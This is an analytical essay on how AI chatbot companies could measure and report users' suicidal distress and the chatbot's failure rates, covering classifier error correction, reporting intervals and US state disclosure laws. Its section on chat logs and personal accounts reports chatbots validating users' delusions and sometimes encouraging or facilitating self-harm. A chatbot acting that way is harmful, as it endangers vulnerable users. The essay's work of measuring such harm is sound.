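The weekly rate should be an average over every week in the period, so that a company can't pick one with a low rate. Companies should describe a distress rate, including its denominator, at least as exactly as OpenAI describes its data on users' languages. OpenAI counts adults who were active in the seven days before the first of each month and assigns each one the language used in the largest share of their messages.

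### Age, country and product

In SAMHSA's survey, 5.1% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had made a suicide plan in the past year, nearly three times the adult rate. A chatbot's overall rate can therefore change just because the age mix of its users does. Suppose 0.12% of adult users and 0.36% of teenage users show signs of suicide planning in a given week. If teenagers go from 10% to 20% of users, the overall rate rises from 0.144% to 0.168%, although neither group's rate has changed.

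Companies can already produce such breakdowns. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) gives usage by age, gender and geography, although the company infers these characteristics and will sometimes get them wrong. Its language data exclude languages with fewer than a million active users. A similar cutoff would suit a distress report. If 0.15% of users were counted, a language with a million users would have about 1,500 people in the count, enough for a fairly stable figure that doesn't expose anyone.

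Companies should report figures for each product separately because the choice of products affects the denominator. OpenAI's usage data cover consumer plans and exclude business and education accounts. If 0.15% of a company's 900 million consumer users mentioned suicide, adding 100 million workplace accounts on which nobody did would lower the rate to 0.135%. Companion characters should also have separate figures, since people use them very differently from a general assistant.

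### Why a report needs both a rate and a count

When a service gains users, the number of people in distress can rise even while the rate falls. If a service grew from 800 million weekly users to a billion and its rate fell from 0.15% to 0.13%, the count would rise from 1.2 million to 1.3 million. The company could truthfully announce a 13% fall in the rate while a critic pointed, just as truthfully, to an 8% rise in the count.

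### Comparing users with the general population

The closest American statistic to OpenAI's figure on suicidal planning is SAMHSA's estimate that 1.8% of adults made a suicide plan in the past year. If ChatGPT's users resembled American adults and everyone who made a plan mentioned it to the chatbot, a weekly rate of 0.15% would mean that each of them did so in about four weeks of the year on average. That seems plausible, so the figure could arise even if ChatGPT made no one suicidal.

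It doesn't rule it out either. If only half of those people confided in ChatGPT, they would have to do so in nearly nine weeks of the year, or some of the 0.15% would have to come from somewhere else. ChatGPT's users are also spread around the world, and they chose to use it.

People also reveal different things to a survey and to a chatbot. SAMHSA's *Any Mental Illness or Serious Thoughts of Suicide in the Past Year* (2025) counts adults who had seriously considered suicide, whether or not they had told anyone. In a second group of 650 Sona users, all with at least mild symptoms, questionnaires set off 234 alerts over the study period and conversations set off 50. Clinicians read the available conversations of people who had reported suicidal thoughts or set off an alert, and found no further case of active suicidal thinking that the system should have caught. Most of the difference therefore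 came from what people chose not to type and from the questionnaire's broader wording. Even a perfect classifier would miss users who don't mention their distress.

Comparisons for psychosis are weaker. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 (0.3%) has schizophrenia. In a 2015 analysis of surveys from 18 countries, John McGrath and colleagues found that 5.8% of people had experienced a hallucination or delusion at some point in their lives. OpenAI's 0.07% is lower than both, but this is not reassuring because it covers only possible emergencies in a single week, and most people with schizophrenia are not in an emergency in any given week. It also includes mania, which is usually a symptom of a different illness.

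National trends can't settle whether chatbots cause harm. SAMHSA found that suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts all declined among Americans aged 12 to 25 between 2021 and 2025, while chatbots became popular. This is evidence against a very large harmful effect. But if chatbots led 10,000 more American adults a year to make a suicide plan, the national total would rise from 4.90 million to 4.91 million, which a survey of 60,000 people could not detect. A company could learn much more from an experiment in which it gave a new model to a random half of its users and compared distress rates in the two halves.

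### How small error rates distort a rare event

Suppose a service has a million users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, show signs of suicidal planning. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 80%, so it finds 1,200 of them and misses 300. It has a specificity of 99.9%, so it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 998,500 users, or about 1,000 people. In total, the classifier flags about 2,200 users, or 0.22%, and about 55% of the flags are correct.

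The result depends heavily on specificity.

| Specificity | False flags | Share of users flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.99% | 100 | 0.13% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.22% | 55% |
| 99.5% | 5,000 | 0.62% | 19% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 1.12% | 11% |

The true rate is 0.15% in every row. A company could multiply its published rate several times over, or cut it by almost half, with a change in specificity small enough to be mistaken for a rounding error.

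Real classifiers have this problem. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* tested a list of words and phrases on 171,468 entries typed by 22 teenagers. Trained raters had labelled 749 entries (0.44%) as suicide-related. The list found 86% of these, but 43% of its flags were wrong, even though these figures imply a specificity of about 99.7%. GPT-4o mini found the same share of true cases but raised more false alarms.

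The more messages a user sends, the more likely a classifier is to flag at least one by mistake. If it judges messages one by one and wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, someone who sends 20 messages a week has a 0.2% chance of a false flag that week, and someone who sends 300 has a 3% chance, assuming the errors are independent. The share of users flagged would therefore rise if people chatted more, even if harm did not. A company that reports a share of users should measure specificity per user.

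Someone can be correctly flagged as at risk of suicide and never die by it. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites an earlier review of 17 models for predicting suicide. Most had good overall accuracy, but no more than 1% of the people they flagged went on to die by suicide.

### Correcting the estimate

If a company knows its classifier's error rates, it can work backwards from the flagged rate to the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978:

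true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The top line subtracts the false flags that would appear if nobody were in distress. The bottom line adjusts for the cases the classifier misses and for the fact that only non-cases can produce false flags. In the example, the top line is 0.0022 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.0012, and the bottom line is 0.8 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.799. Dividing the top by the bottom gives 0.0015, or 0.15%, which is the rate the example started with.

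OpenAI did not say whether its 0.15% was a flagged rate or a corrected one. If it was a flagged rate and the classifier had the error rates above, the true rate was about 0.06%, or 500,000 people instead of 1.2 million. With the same sensitivity and a specificity of 99.99%, the true rate was about 0.175%, or 1.4 million people. With a specificity of 99.85%, every flag could have been false. Readers cannot tell which of these is right without the error rates, so a law should require companies to publish them with the estimate.

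McBain and colleagues published enough figures to try the correction on real data. Their classifier had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. At that specificity, it would flag 5% of conversations even if none concerned mental health, which is more than the 4.90% it did flag. The formula therefore gives a true rate of about minus 0.1%, which is impossible. If the specificity was 97%, the formula gives 2.3%. Their validation sample of 370 conversations was too small to rule out either specificity.

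This can be consistent with the 67% precision they also reported, because precision depends on how common the cases are and doesn't carry over from one sample to another where cases are rarer. Their figures imply that the classifier flagged about 13% of the validation sample, nearly three times the share it flagged in the full set.

Researchers had the same difficulty early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they tested people in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reports that the test's specificity was probably between 98.8% and 99.8%. One reanalysis estimated that between 0% and 2.1% of people had antibodies.

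A tool can be excellent for finding patients and still be poor for measuring a rare event. Sona's classifier, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, caught all 58 dialogues with active suicidal thoughts in an outside test and wrongly flagged two of 309 others, which puts its specificity between 97.7% and 99.8%. Among a million users with a true rate of 0.15%, it would produce between 2,000 and 23,000 false flags alongside 1,500 true cases. Clinicians can tolerate some false alarms, since the worst result is usually an unnecessary phone call, but an uncertainty of 21,000 people is too large for a published rate.

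*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a margin of error for the corrected figure that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. For a rare event, most of that uncertainty comes from specificity, so a company mainly needs people to label many non-cases. With 1,000 labelled non-cases and a measured specificity of 99.9%, the corrected rate in the example could be between zero and about 0.4%. Narrowing that range to between 0.12% and 0.18% takes about 96,000 labelled non-cases. The raters in the keyboard study labelled more entries than that, but their entries were much shorter than a week of someone's chats.

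Low sensitivity makes the formula's denominator small, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this makes the correction unstable. If a classifier finds only 20% of cases, the company divides by about 0.2, which makes any error in the numerator five times as large.

The error rates also have to come from conversations like the ones the company is measuring. A classifier tested on written English dialogues may do worse on teenagers' slang or Hindi. Labeling more conversations of the wrong kind won't help, as *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out about a similar correction.

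*Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) used a cheaper design to find mentions of pregnancy in 5 million Texas police crash reports. About one report in a thousand mentioned a pregnancy. A keyword search picked out 6,840 reports, and an AI model confirmed that 5,333 of them did. People checked a sample of the model's answers. The model also read 499,306 of the remaining reports to estimate how many the search had missed. The final estimate was 5,467 reports, with a range of 5,306 to 5,577. Rafe and Das applied the Rogan-Gladen correction only to the reports the search had picked out, where mentions of pregnancy were common enough for it to work.

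A chatbot company could use a similar method. Suppose a deliberately broad classifier flags 10,000 of a million users. Clinicians read the chats of a random 1,000 flagged users and confirm 145 cases, so the flagged group contains between about 1,230 and 1,670 true cases. They also read the chats of 20,000 unflagged users and find one more case. The best estimate of missed cases is then about 50, but the number could be as high as 275. Missed cases are the hardest part to estimate precisely, and a company that wants a low figure has an incentive not to look for them.

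### News reports, personal accounts and chat logs

Without regular company reports, researchers have turned to other sources. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues tried to estimate how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations where American users sought support. They began with two databases of news reports about harm from AI.

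Mengesha and colleagues found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 in the AI Incident Database. The number of harms in those entries rose from two to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025, largely because OpenAI published a statistic on suicidal users. The entry about that statistic and another about an assessment of harmful chatbot characters accounted for almost all of the increase. In a similar database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, matching entries rose from eight to 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

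News databases can't show how often harm occurs, because journalists write about lawsuits and deaths, not ordinary bad replies. They do give a minimum count, and they help investigators see how a harm happens. A rise in entries may mean more harm, more users or more interest from editors.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore made a separate estimate from OpenAI's 0.15% figure, user numbers and web traffic. They concluded that American conversations of this kind rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those with a bad reply rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Chatbots would then have become safer per conversation, with the share that included a bad reply falling from 60% to about a third.

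The direction of the estimates is believable, but the totals are probably much too high. The share of bad replies comes from OpenAI's results on deliberately difficult tests, which OpenAI had warned do not represent average traffic. The estimates also apply ChatGPT's rate from October 2025 to every chatbot and every month since January 2024. The model behind them gave only a 59% probability that harm per conversation was falling while use increased. The estimates are a good attempt with the available data, and they mostly show how much everyone depends on a single disclosure from one company.

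Personal accounts contain details that news stories and company statistics leave out. Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 accounts from a web form that the Human Line Project ran between August 2025 and February 2026. People who felt harmed wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Raters found delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. More than half of the 185 accounts described social isolation. Four, all second-hand, described a death by suicide.

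Because people chose to send in these accounts, the 55% with delusions is not the rate among all users, or even among users harmed by chatbots. The results also differed greatly by source. Isolation was 54 percentage points more common in second-hand accounts than in first-hand ones, perhaps because relatives notice things that the person doesn't, or because they write only about severe cases. Morrin and colleagues call their results preliminary signal detection and say the results show neither prevalence nor causation. In a periodic report, accounts like these belong in the list of safety signals.

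Chat logs are better evidence of what the chatbot said. Moore and colleagues obtained the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, a total of 391,562 messages. An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' own 78% of the time in a sample they checked. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. The model flagged 81 messages as suicidal, and two researchers confirmed 69 of them. In about 10% of cases, the chatbot responded to suicidal thoughts by encouraging or facilitating self-harm.

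These percentages describe 19 unusual people, all of whom showed evidence of delusions because the researchers excluded logs without it. The researchers also read only the messages that the model had flagged, so they could calculate its precision (85%) but not its sensitivity, which depends on how many suicidal messages it missed. Moore and colleagues themselves recommend "a healthy uncertainty around claims of proportion" that rely on AI labelling.

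Their data also suggest that message rates can understate harm. The 69 confirmed messages are about 0.02% of the total, less than half of OpenAI's 0.05% for all ChatGPT messages, even though one of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The definitions differ, and Moore and colleagues set a strict threshold for flagging. But these users also wrote so much about other things that their suicidal messages were a very small share of the total.

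### The minimum table

Mengesha and colleagues suggest a template for any count of AI harm, in which the designer must name the people at risk, their exposure, the event and the period. For its report, a chatbot company could ask, "Among users aged 13 to 17 who sent a message in a given week, how many showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent?"

The table below shows the minimum a six-monthly report should contain for each type of distress, using invented figures for a service with 900 million weekly users. The report should also name the classifier's version, since a new version can change the reported rate even if the amount of distress hasn't changed.

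| Item | What the company publishes | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case definition | The regulator's wording, with borderline examples | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent |
| Denominator | Which users, products and dates it covers | 900 million weekly users of consumer plans, averaged over 26 weeks |
| Flagged rate | The classifier's uncorrected result | 0.22% |
| Error rates | Sensitivity and specificity for users, with the number of human labels behind each | 80% (1,000 cases) and 99.9% (96,000 non-cases) |
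| Weekly distress rate | The corrected rate and its margin of error | 0.15% (0.12% to 0.18%) |
| Weekly number of people | The same estimate as a count | 1.35 million (1.1 to 1.6 million) |
| Share over six months | Distinct users who showed signs at least once | 1.3% |
| Failure rate | Share of replies to confirmed cases that fell short of the standard, with dangerous replies listed separately | 3.5% of 2,000 replies, including 0.4% that were dangerous |
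| Outcome count | Known deaths, suicide attempts and hospital admissions, with how the company learned of them, labelled as a minimum | 9 deaths, 22 attempts and 40 admissions, from complaints, lawsuits and news reports |
| Breakdowns | Distress and failure rates by age group, country and product, with error rates for each group large enough to test | Ages 13 to 17: distress rate 0.36%, failure rate 5% |

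## Setting the reporting interval and keeping reports comparable

Readers can't tell from a single report whether a company's distress and failure rates are changing. The company has to report again soon enough for the comparison to be useful, and measure the same things in the same way. Reporting every six months suits the largest services best, as long as they also report after a major model change and have a much faster way to disclose emergencies.

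### How often the default model changes

Most ChatGPT users talk to the default model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record 14 launches or updates of that model between August 2025 and October 2026. Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026) reports another in November.

| Date | Default model | Days until the next change |
| --- | --- | --- |
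| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 8 |
| 15 August | GPT-5 with a warmer personality | 49 |
| 3 October | GPT-5 Instant, retrained to respond better to distress | 40 |
| 12 November | GPT-5.1 | 29 |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 | 42 |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant with a more conversational personality | 19 |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant with a more measured tone | 21 |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | 13 |
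| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant with fewer teasing follow-ups | 50 |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | 23 |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant with a more natural style | 27 |
| 24 June | GPT-5.5 Instant, better at carrying context between messages | 43 |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol (Plus and Pro plans) and GPT-5.6 Luna (free and Go plans) | 62 |
| 7 October | GPT-6 Sol (most paid plans) and GPT-6 Luna (free and Go plans) | about 48 |
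| 24 November (date reported) | A version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation | |

A yearly figure for ChatGPT starting on 7 August 2025 would average over 12 default versions, none of which lasted more than 50 days. ChatGPT had eight default versions in the first half of 2026, five of them in the first quarter, so even quarterly reports would need a separate failure rate for each version.

The date of a conversation doesn't reliably show which model generated the replies. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 to paying users first and let them keep using GPT-5 for three months. It also said in October 2025 that it would send sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant when users had selected certain other models. A company should therefore record which model generated each reply it samples.

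### How fast a bad update can spread

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say the company withdrew a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, in June 2025 after automated monitoring found an increase in content flags. OpenAI had released the version less than a week earlier to improve the length of replies. A change that sounds harmless can still have side effects, which a company can notice within days.

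If an update to ChatGPT raised the share of poor replies to suicidal messages from 1% to 3%, and it received 9 million such messages a week, it would give 180,000 more poor replies each week and 4.7 million more over six months. If companies have two months to prepare a report, readers could wait 14 months to learn of the problem from a yearly report, eight from a half-yearly one and five from a quarterly one. Even quarterly reports are too slow for emergencies, which need a separate reporting route, as they do for drugs.

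### How many users a comparison needs

Suppose the true weekly rate of suicidal planning falls from 0.15% to 0.135%. With a million users in each period, a company would expect to find 1,500 cases and then 1,350. Both counts vary by chance, and the standard error of the difference is the square root of 1,500 + 1,350, or about 53 cases. The fall of 150 is 2.8 standard errors, which is just enough to give the company an 80% chance of detecting it with a 5% risk of seeing a change when there is none.

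The number of users needed in each period is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and risk of error.

| Rate falls from 0.15% to | Relative fall | Users needed in each period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.075% | 50% | 31,000 |
| 0.105% | 30% | 99,000 |
| 0.12% | 20% | 235,000 |
| 0.135% | 10% | 993,000 |
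| 0.1425% | 5% | 4.1 million |
| 0.1485% | 1% | 104 million |

These figures assume a perfect classifier. If the classifier had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, a company would need about 2.3 million users to detect the 10% fall, because missed cases shrink the measured difference and false positives add noise.

ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, enough to detect even a 1% fall in cases. A companion app with 100,000 users could reliably detect only a fall of about 30% or more. An app with 10,000 users would have about 15 cases, too few to detect any but a very large change.

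A law could reasonably require services with at least 10 million weekly users to report distress rates every six months, and those with at least a million to report them yearly. For smaller services, trends in the rate would be mostly noise. But a small app for lonely teenagers may be more dangerous per user than ChatGPT, so every service should have to report the deaths it knows about. Small companies can also test their models on a shared set of difficult conversations, since these tests don't depend on the number of users.

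Measuring failure rates takes much less data than measuring the share of users who are suicidal, because poor replies are much more common among sensitive conversations than suicidal users are among all users. To detect a rise from 3.5% to 5%, reviewers would have to judge about 2,800 replies from each version, ideally no more than one per user. A company the size of OpenAI could do this for every important model change.

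The distress rate depends largely on who uses the chatbot and what is happening in their lives, so it will usually change gradually. The failure rate can jump as soon as a company releases a new model. It therefore makes sense to report the distress rate on fixed dates, and the failure rate on those dates and after major releases.

### Choosing the interval

People have to check the classifier's work, which is probably the most expensive part of a report. Reading the chats of 1,000 flagged and 20,000 unflagged users, at five minutes per user, would take 1,750 hours, or about one person's working year.

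| Interval | Default versions covered, with example | Longest wait for readers | Reviewing time per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly | 12 (August 2025 to August 2026) | 14 months | 1,750 hours |
| Half-yearly | 8 (January to June 2026) | 8 months | 3,500 hours |
| Quarterly | 5 (January to March 2026) | 5 months | 7,000 hours |
| After every change of default | 1 | nearly 4 months | 21,000 hours, for 12 reports |

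OpenAI could afford to report at any of these intervals. A better argument against quarterly reports is that regulators have to read them, and European drug regulators already struggle with their backlog. A half-yearly report can still give separate figures for each quarter, as Meta's reports do, and it would match the EU's schedule for large platforms. Because students' use and people's moods may vary with the seasons, readers should compare each half-year with the same half of the previous year.

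Reports triggered by a release are useful if the law limits them to major changes. OpenAI already publishes safety test results with new models. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for example, appeared on the day those models began to reach ChatGPT users and has sections on mental health and users under 18. But tests before release can't show how a model will perform with the whole public, so a special report should follow once enough people have used the model.

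OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-5.1 system card that the Instant version did slightly worse on its difficult mental health tests than the October 2025 model it succeeded, though still better than the August model. The company also referred to early measurements from live use, so it can evidently begin checking real conversations around the time of a release.

A company should have to file a special report when it introduces a new default model, or when an update changes the model's score on a fixed set of tests by more than a stated amount. The law shouldn't rely on a model's name to identify major changes. OpenAI still called its October 2025 model GPT-5, yet credited it with cutting poor replies by 65% to 80%.

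### When the classifier changes but the users don't

ChatGPT has so many users that chance can rarely explain a noticeable change in its reported distress rate, but a new classifier easily can. If 1,500 of a million users show signs of suicidal planning in each of two reporting periods, the reported rate can still change if the company switches classifiers between them.

| | Old classifier | New classifier |
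| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 99.9% | 99.95% |
| True cases flagged | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| False flags | about 1,000 | about 500 |
| Share of users flagged | 0.22% | 0.17% |

The flagged rate falls by 23% even though the users are exactly the same. With a billion users, it would look as if half a million people had recovered. A significance test wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the fall is about eight standard errors even with a million users.

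The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 0.15% both times, but only if the company measures the new classifier's specificity. If it keeps using the old value, the corrected rate drops to about 0.09%, which is an even larger false improvement.

Better detection can also make a company look worse. If the old classifier's sensitivity rose from 80% to 90%, with its specificity unchanged, the flagged rate would rise from 0.22% to 0.235%. A company that expected bad headlines about the increase might delay the improvement.

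### Fixed definitions and fixed tests

The simplest safeguard is for companies to keep the same case definitions, denominators and age groups for a stated term. Two years would cover four half-yearly reports, so each half of the first year could be compared with the same half of the second. Companies could still improve their classifiers during the term.

Each company also needs a fixed reference set of conversations that clinicians have labelled. If it runs the old and new classifiers on this set, any difference in their results comes from the classifiers. The set has to be large because, among 10,000 users with no signs of suicidal planning, the two classifiers in the table would make about 10 and 5 false flags, a difference that could be chance. Among 100,000, they would make about 100 and 50, a difference much less likely to be chance.

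An independent body should keep part of the set secret so that developers can't tune their classifiers to it. It should also add new conversations each year, because slang changes, and report results for the old and new parts separately.

Comparing the chatbots themselves requires a separate set of test conversations. OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its mental health tests were new and "may evolve over time". A year later, its safety report for GPT-6 listed MentalHealthBench and tests with simulated users. Scores on different tests can't be compared, but OpenAI could run an old model on the new tests if it still has the model. A law should therefore require companies to keep retired default models and classifiers for several years.

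### What death certificates teach about bridging

Government statisticians have long had to change their methods while keeping their figures comparable over time. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the World Health Organization's system of codes for illnesses and causes of death. The United States switched from the ninth revision to the tenth for deaths from 1999 onwards. ICD-10 had about 8,000 categories, up from about 5,000, and different rules for choosing the underlying cause when a death certificate lists several causes.

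Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, measured the effect using a large sample of 1996 death certificates classified under both revisions. For each cause, they divided the number of deaths under ICD-10 by the number under ICD-9 to get a comparability ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the new revision made no net difference to the count. Statistics Canada's *Comparability of ICD-10 and ICD-9 for Mortality Statistics in Canada* describes a similar Canadian study of deaths in 1999.

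Some ratios were far from 1, such as the 0.6974 for influenza and pneumonia in *Comparability Ratio*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That means about 30% fewer of the same deaths were attributed to these illnesses under ICD-10. Its rules treat pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions, so coders more often choose one of those conditions as the underlying cause.

The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* shows how to use a comparability ratio. Wisconsin had 317 deaths from septicemia, a severe blood infection, in 1998. Multiplying that by the ratio for septicemia, 1.19, gives 377. If the state had counted 377 septicemia deaths in 1999, the 19% rise in the raw figures would have come entirely from the new codes.

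A chatbot company can bridge a change of classifier in the same way, by running both versions on the same conversations for at least three months. In the earlier example, the new classifier flags 0.17% of users and the old one 0.22%, a ratio of about 0.77. The company multiplies its previous flagged rate of 0.22% by this ratio to get a comparable rate of 0.17%. If the new classifier flags 0.16% in the next period, the like-for-like fall is about 6%, not the 27% implied by the published rates.

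The company needs a separate ratio for every group whose trend it publishes. CDC warns that its own ratios may not suit figures for a particular age, race or sex. In the chatbot example, suppose 0.36% of teenagers show signs of suicidal planning. The old classifier would flag 0.388% of them and the new one 0.338%, a ratio of 0.87. If the company used the overall ratio of 0.77, it would report a rise of 13% among teenagers even though the true rate hadn't changed.

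### Restating figures and logging changes

Once a company has measured how a new classifier changes its figures, it should restate its past figures and publish them beside the originals. Running the new classifier on old conversations could understate past harm, because some of those conversations will be gone and users may be especially likely to delete chats about suicide. Multiplying the old figures by the ratio between the two classifiers' counts on the same conversations avoids this problem, though the ratio becomes less reliable further back, as users and their language change. Restating the last four reports would usually be enough.

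The company should also log every change that could affect the figures, including changes outside its models and classifiers, with the dates, reason and measured effect of each. For example, in January 2026 OpenAI began using a system that predicts which accounts belong to under-18s, which could move people between the age groups in a report.

OpenAI's existing release notes are a helpful but incomplete log. Its model notes have no entries for the launches of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 Instant, which appear only in its ChatGPT notes. The two sets give different dates for removing GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT. Neither includes the safety summaries that OpenAI described in May 2026, even though these could change its failure rate. These flaws are understandable in notes for ordinary users, but a statistical record would have to be stricter.

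A log must also allow late entries. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI accidentally shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent on difficult questions at one setting, and restored the setting on 4 February. A company can't log an accident like this when it happens, but it can add both dates once it finds out.

### Do fixed measures lock in bad ones?

A regulator that never changes its definitions might be left with poor ones. Clinicians are still learning what distress looks like in conversations with a chatbot, and the first definition of emotional reliance will probably need to be revised.

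Bridging largely answers this objection, because a company can improve the method and still show readers how old figures relate to new ones. American statisticians have used ten revisions of the ICD since 1900 and measured the effect of changing revisions at least since the fifth, which came into use in 1939. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that revisions are expensive and often disrupt trends, but consider them essential for keeping up with medicine. Chatbots change faster than causes of death, so a two-year term makes more sense than a ten-year one. If a definition turns out to be seriously wrong, the regulator should be able to replace it early, with the same bridging.

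Some changes are too large to adjust for with a ratio. If a regulator added eating disorders to the suicide category, the old and new figures would measure different things. The company should then start a new series and continue the old one alongside it for at least a year.

### A specimen calendar

The calendar below is for one service with more than 10 million weekly users. It assumes that the company releases a major new model in October and plans to change its classifier the following January.

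| Date | What the company does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 January 2028 | Starts collecting data under definitions fixed until the end of 2029 |
| 30 June | Closes its data for January to June (the data lock point) |
| 1 September | Publishes the report, with figures by quarter and model version and the change log |
| 1 October | Starts running the old and new classifiers on the same conversations |
| 10 October | Releases the new default model and publishes its scores on the fixed tests |
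| 24 October | Closes a two-week sample of the new model's replies |
| 9 November | Publishes a special report comparing the new model's failure rate with its predecessor's |
| 31 December | Reaches the data lock point for July to December |
| 1 January 2029 | Switches to the new classifier |
| 1 March | Publishes the report for July to December, with the ratios between the two classifiers |
| 1 September | Publishes the first report that uses the new classifier, with the 2028 figures restated |

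ChatGPT had 12 default versions in the year from August 2025. Ten lasted long enough for a two-week sample, but only five were still the default after 30 days, so some special reports would describe a model the company had already replaced. Those reports would still be worth publishing, since an updated model may have the same faults.

The fast route would run all year. Each week, the company would compare its flagged rate and an automated estimate of its failure rate with the average of the previous four weeks, using the same classifier for all five weeks. If either rose by 20% or more, the company would tell the regulator within 72 hours and publish a short notice within 15 days, giving the size of the rise, the likely cause and what the company had done in response. It would report any death it learned of in the same way, even if neither rate had risen that much.

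Chance would almost never cause a 20% rise in the flagged rate at ChatGPT's size. A service with 100,000 weekly users might flag about 220 people a week, and chance alone would trigger a notice roughly once every five years. News of a celebrity's suicide could also raise the rate without any fault in the chatbot, and the notice could explain that. The 72-hour limit is demanding but realistic, because OpenAI took less than a week to release the faulty version of o4-mini, notice the problem and begin withdrawing it.

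## What the law already requires

California, Oregon and Washington require companies to produce a yearly count of crisis referrals, the messages in which a chatbot points a user to a suicide hotline or similar service. This is the closest American law comes to requiring regular reporting of user harm. Companies can produce the count easily, but a rise can mean that a chatbot has become either safer or more dangerous.

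### The three referral counts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that offer companion chatbots to report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting on 1 July 2027. The report gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year. It also describes the company's protocols for responding to suicidal users and for preventing the chatbot from discussing suicide with them. The office posts the data online.

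The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires each company to publish its own report. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires companies to display the count and their protocols on their websites and inside their apps, but doesn't require a separate report.

| | California, SB 243 | Oregon, SB 1546 | Washington, HB 2225 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
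| In force | 1 January 2026, with reports from 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Where readers find the count | On the Office of Suicide Prevention's website | On a public website | On the company's website and in its app |
| Deadline | Yearly, with no later dates stated | 31 December each year | None stated |
| Minimum size of company | None | None | None |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation, for $1,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater | The same | The attorney general and private plaintiffs, under consumer protection law |

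Washington's rule is the best of the three for ordinary users because they will see the figure where they use the chatbot. In 2026, a New Mexico judge criticised Meta because its users could hardly find its safety reports.

California requires the report to contain "only the information listed" in the statute, which doesn't include the number of users. A company that wanted readers to compare its referral count with its number of users would have to publish the number of users somewhere else.

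The figures will also be old. Under California's law, companies can wait 18 months to report a referral made on 1 January 2026. Oregon's first reports are due by 31 December 2027, but they cover the previous calendar year, 2026, when the law isn't yet in force. Read literally, the law could mean that the first useful figures aren't due until the end of 2028, almost two years after the first referrals they count. Mondaq points out a similar problem in Washington, where companies can't be sure whether to count referrals from before the law took effect.

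SB 243 also leaves open whether the referral count covers only Californians or all users, and how often a chatbot should repeat a referral to the same person. A company could therefore truthfully report very different totals. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates implied about 9 million messages a week with suicidal indicators. If ChatGPT answered each with a referral, it would issue about 470 million a year worldwide. If it instead showed one referral a week to each of the 1.2 million users with explicit signs of planning, the total would be 62 million. If, for illustration, 2% of those users were in California, a count limited to the state could be as low as 1.2 million.

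Enforcement of the reporting clause looks weak in California and Oregon. California's SB 243 gives the Office of Suicide Prevention no power to check a count or fine a company for a false one. Users can sue only over an injury that resulted from a violation, and it is hard to see how a late or incomplete report would injure anyone. Washington's attorney general will enforce that state's law, according to Hunton, so the state can act on a missing figure even if no user was injured.

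### Whether the laws cover ChatGPT

California law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The law excludes simple voice assistants, video game characters that can't discuss subjects like self-harm, and bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

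ChatGPT probably meets this definition. It can remember earlier conversations, and many people use it for company as well as work, so it isn't used "only" for an excluded purpose. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that the definition is likely to capture some general-purpose chatbots.

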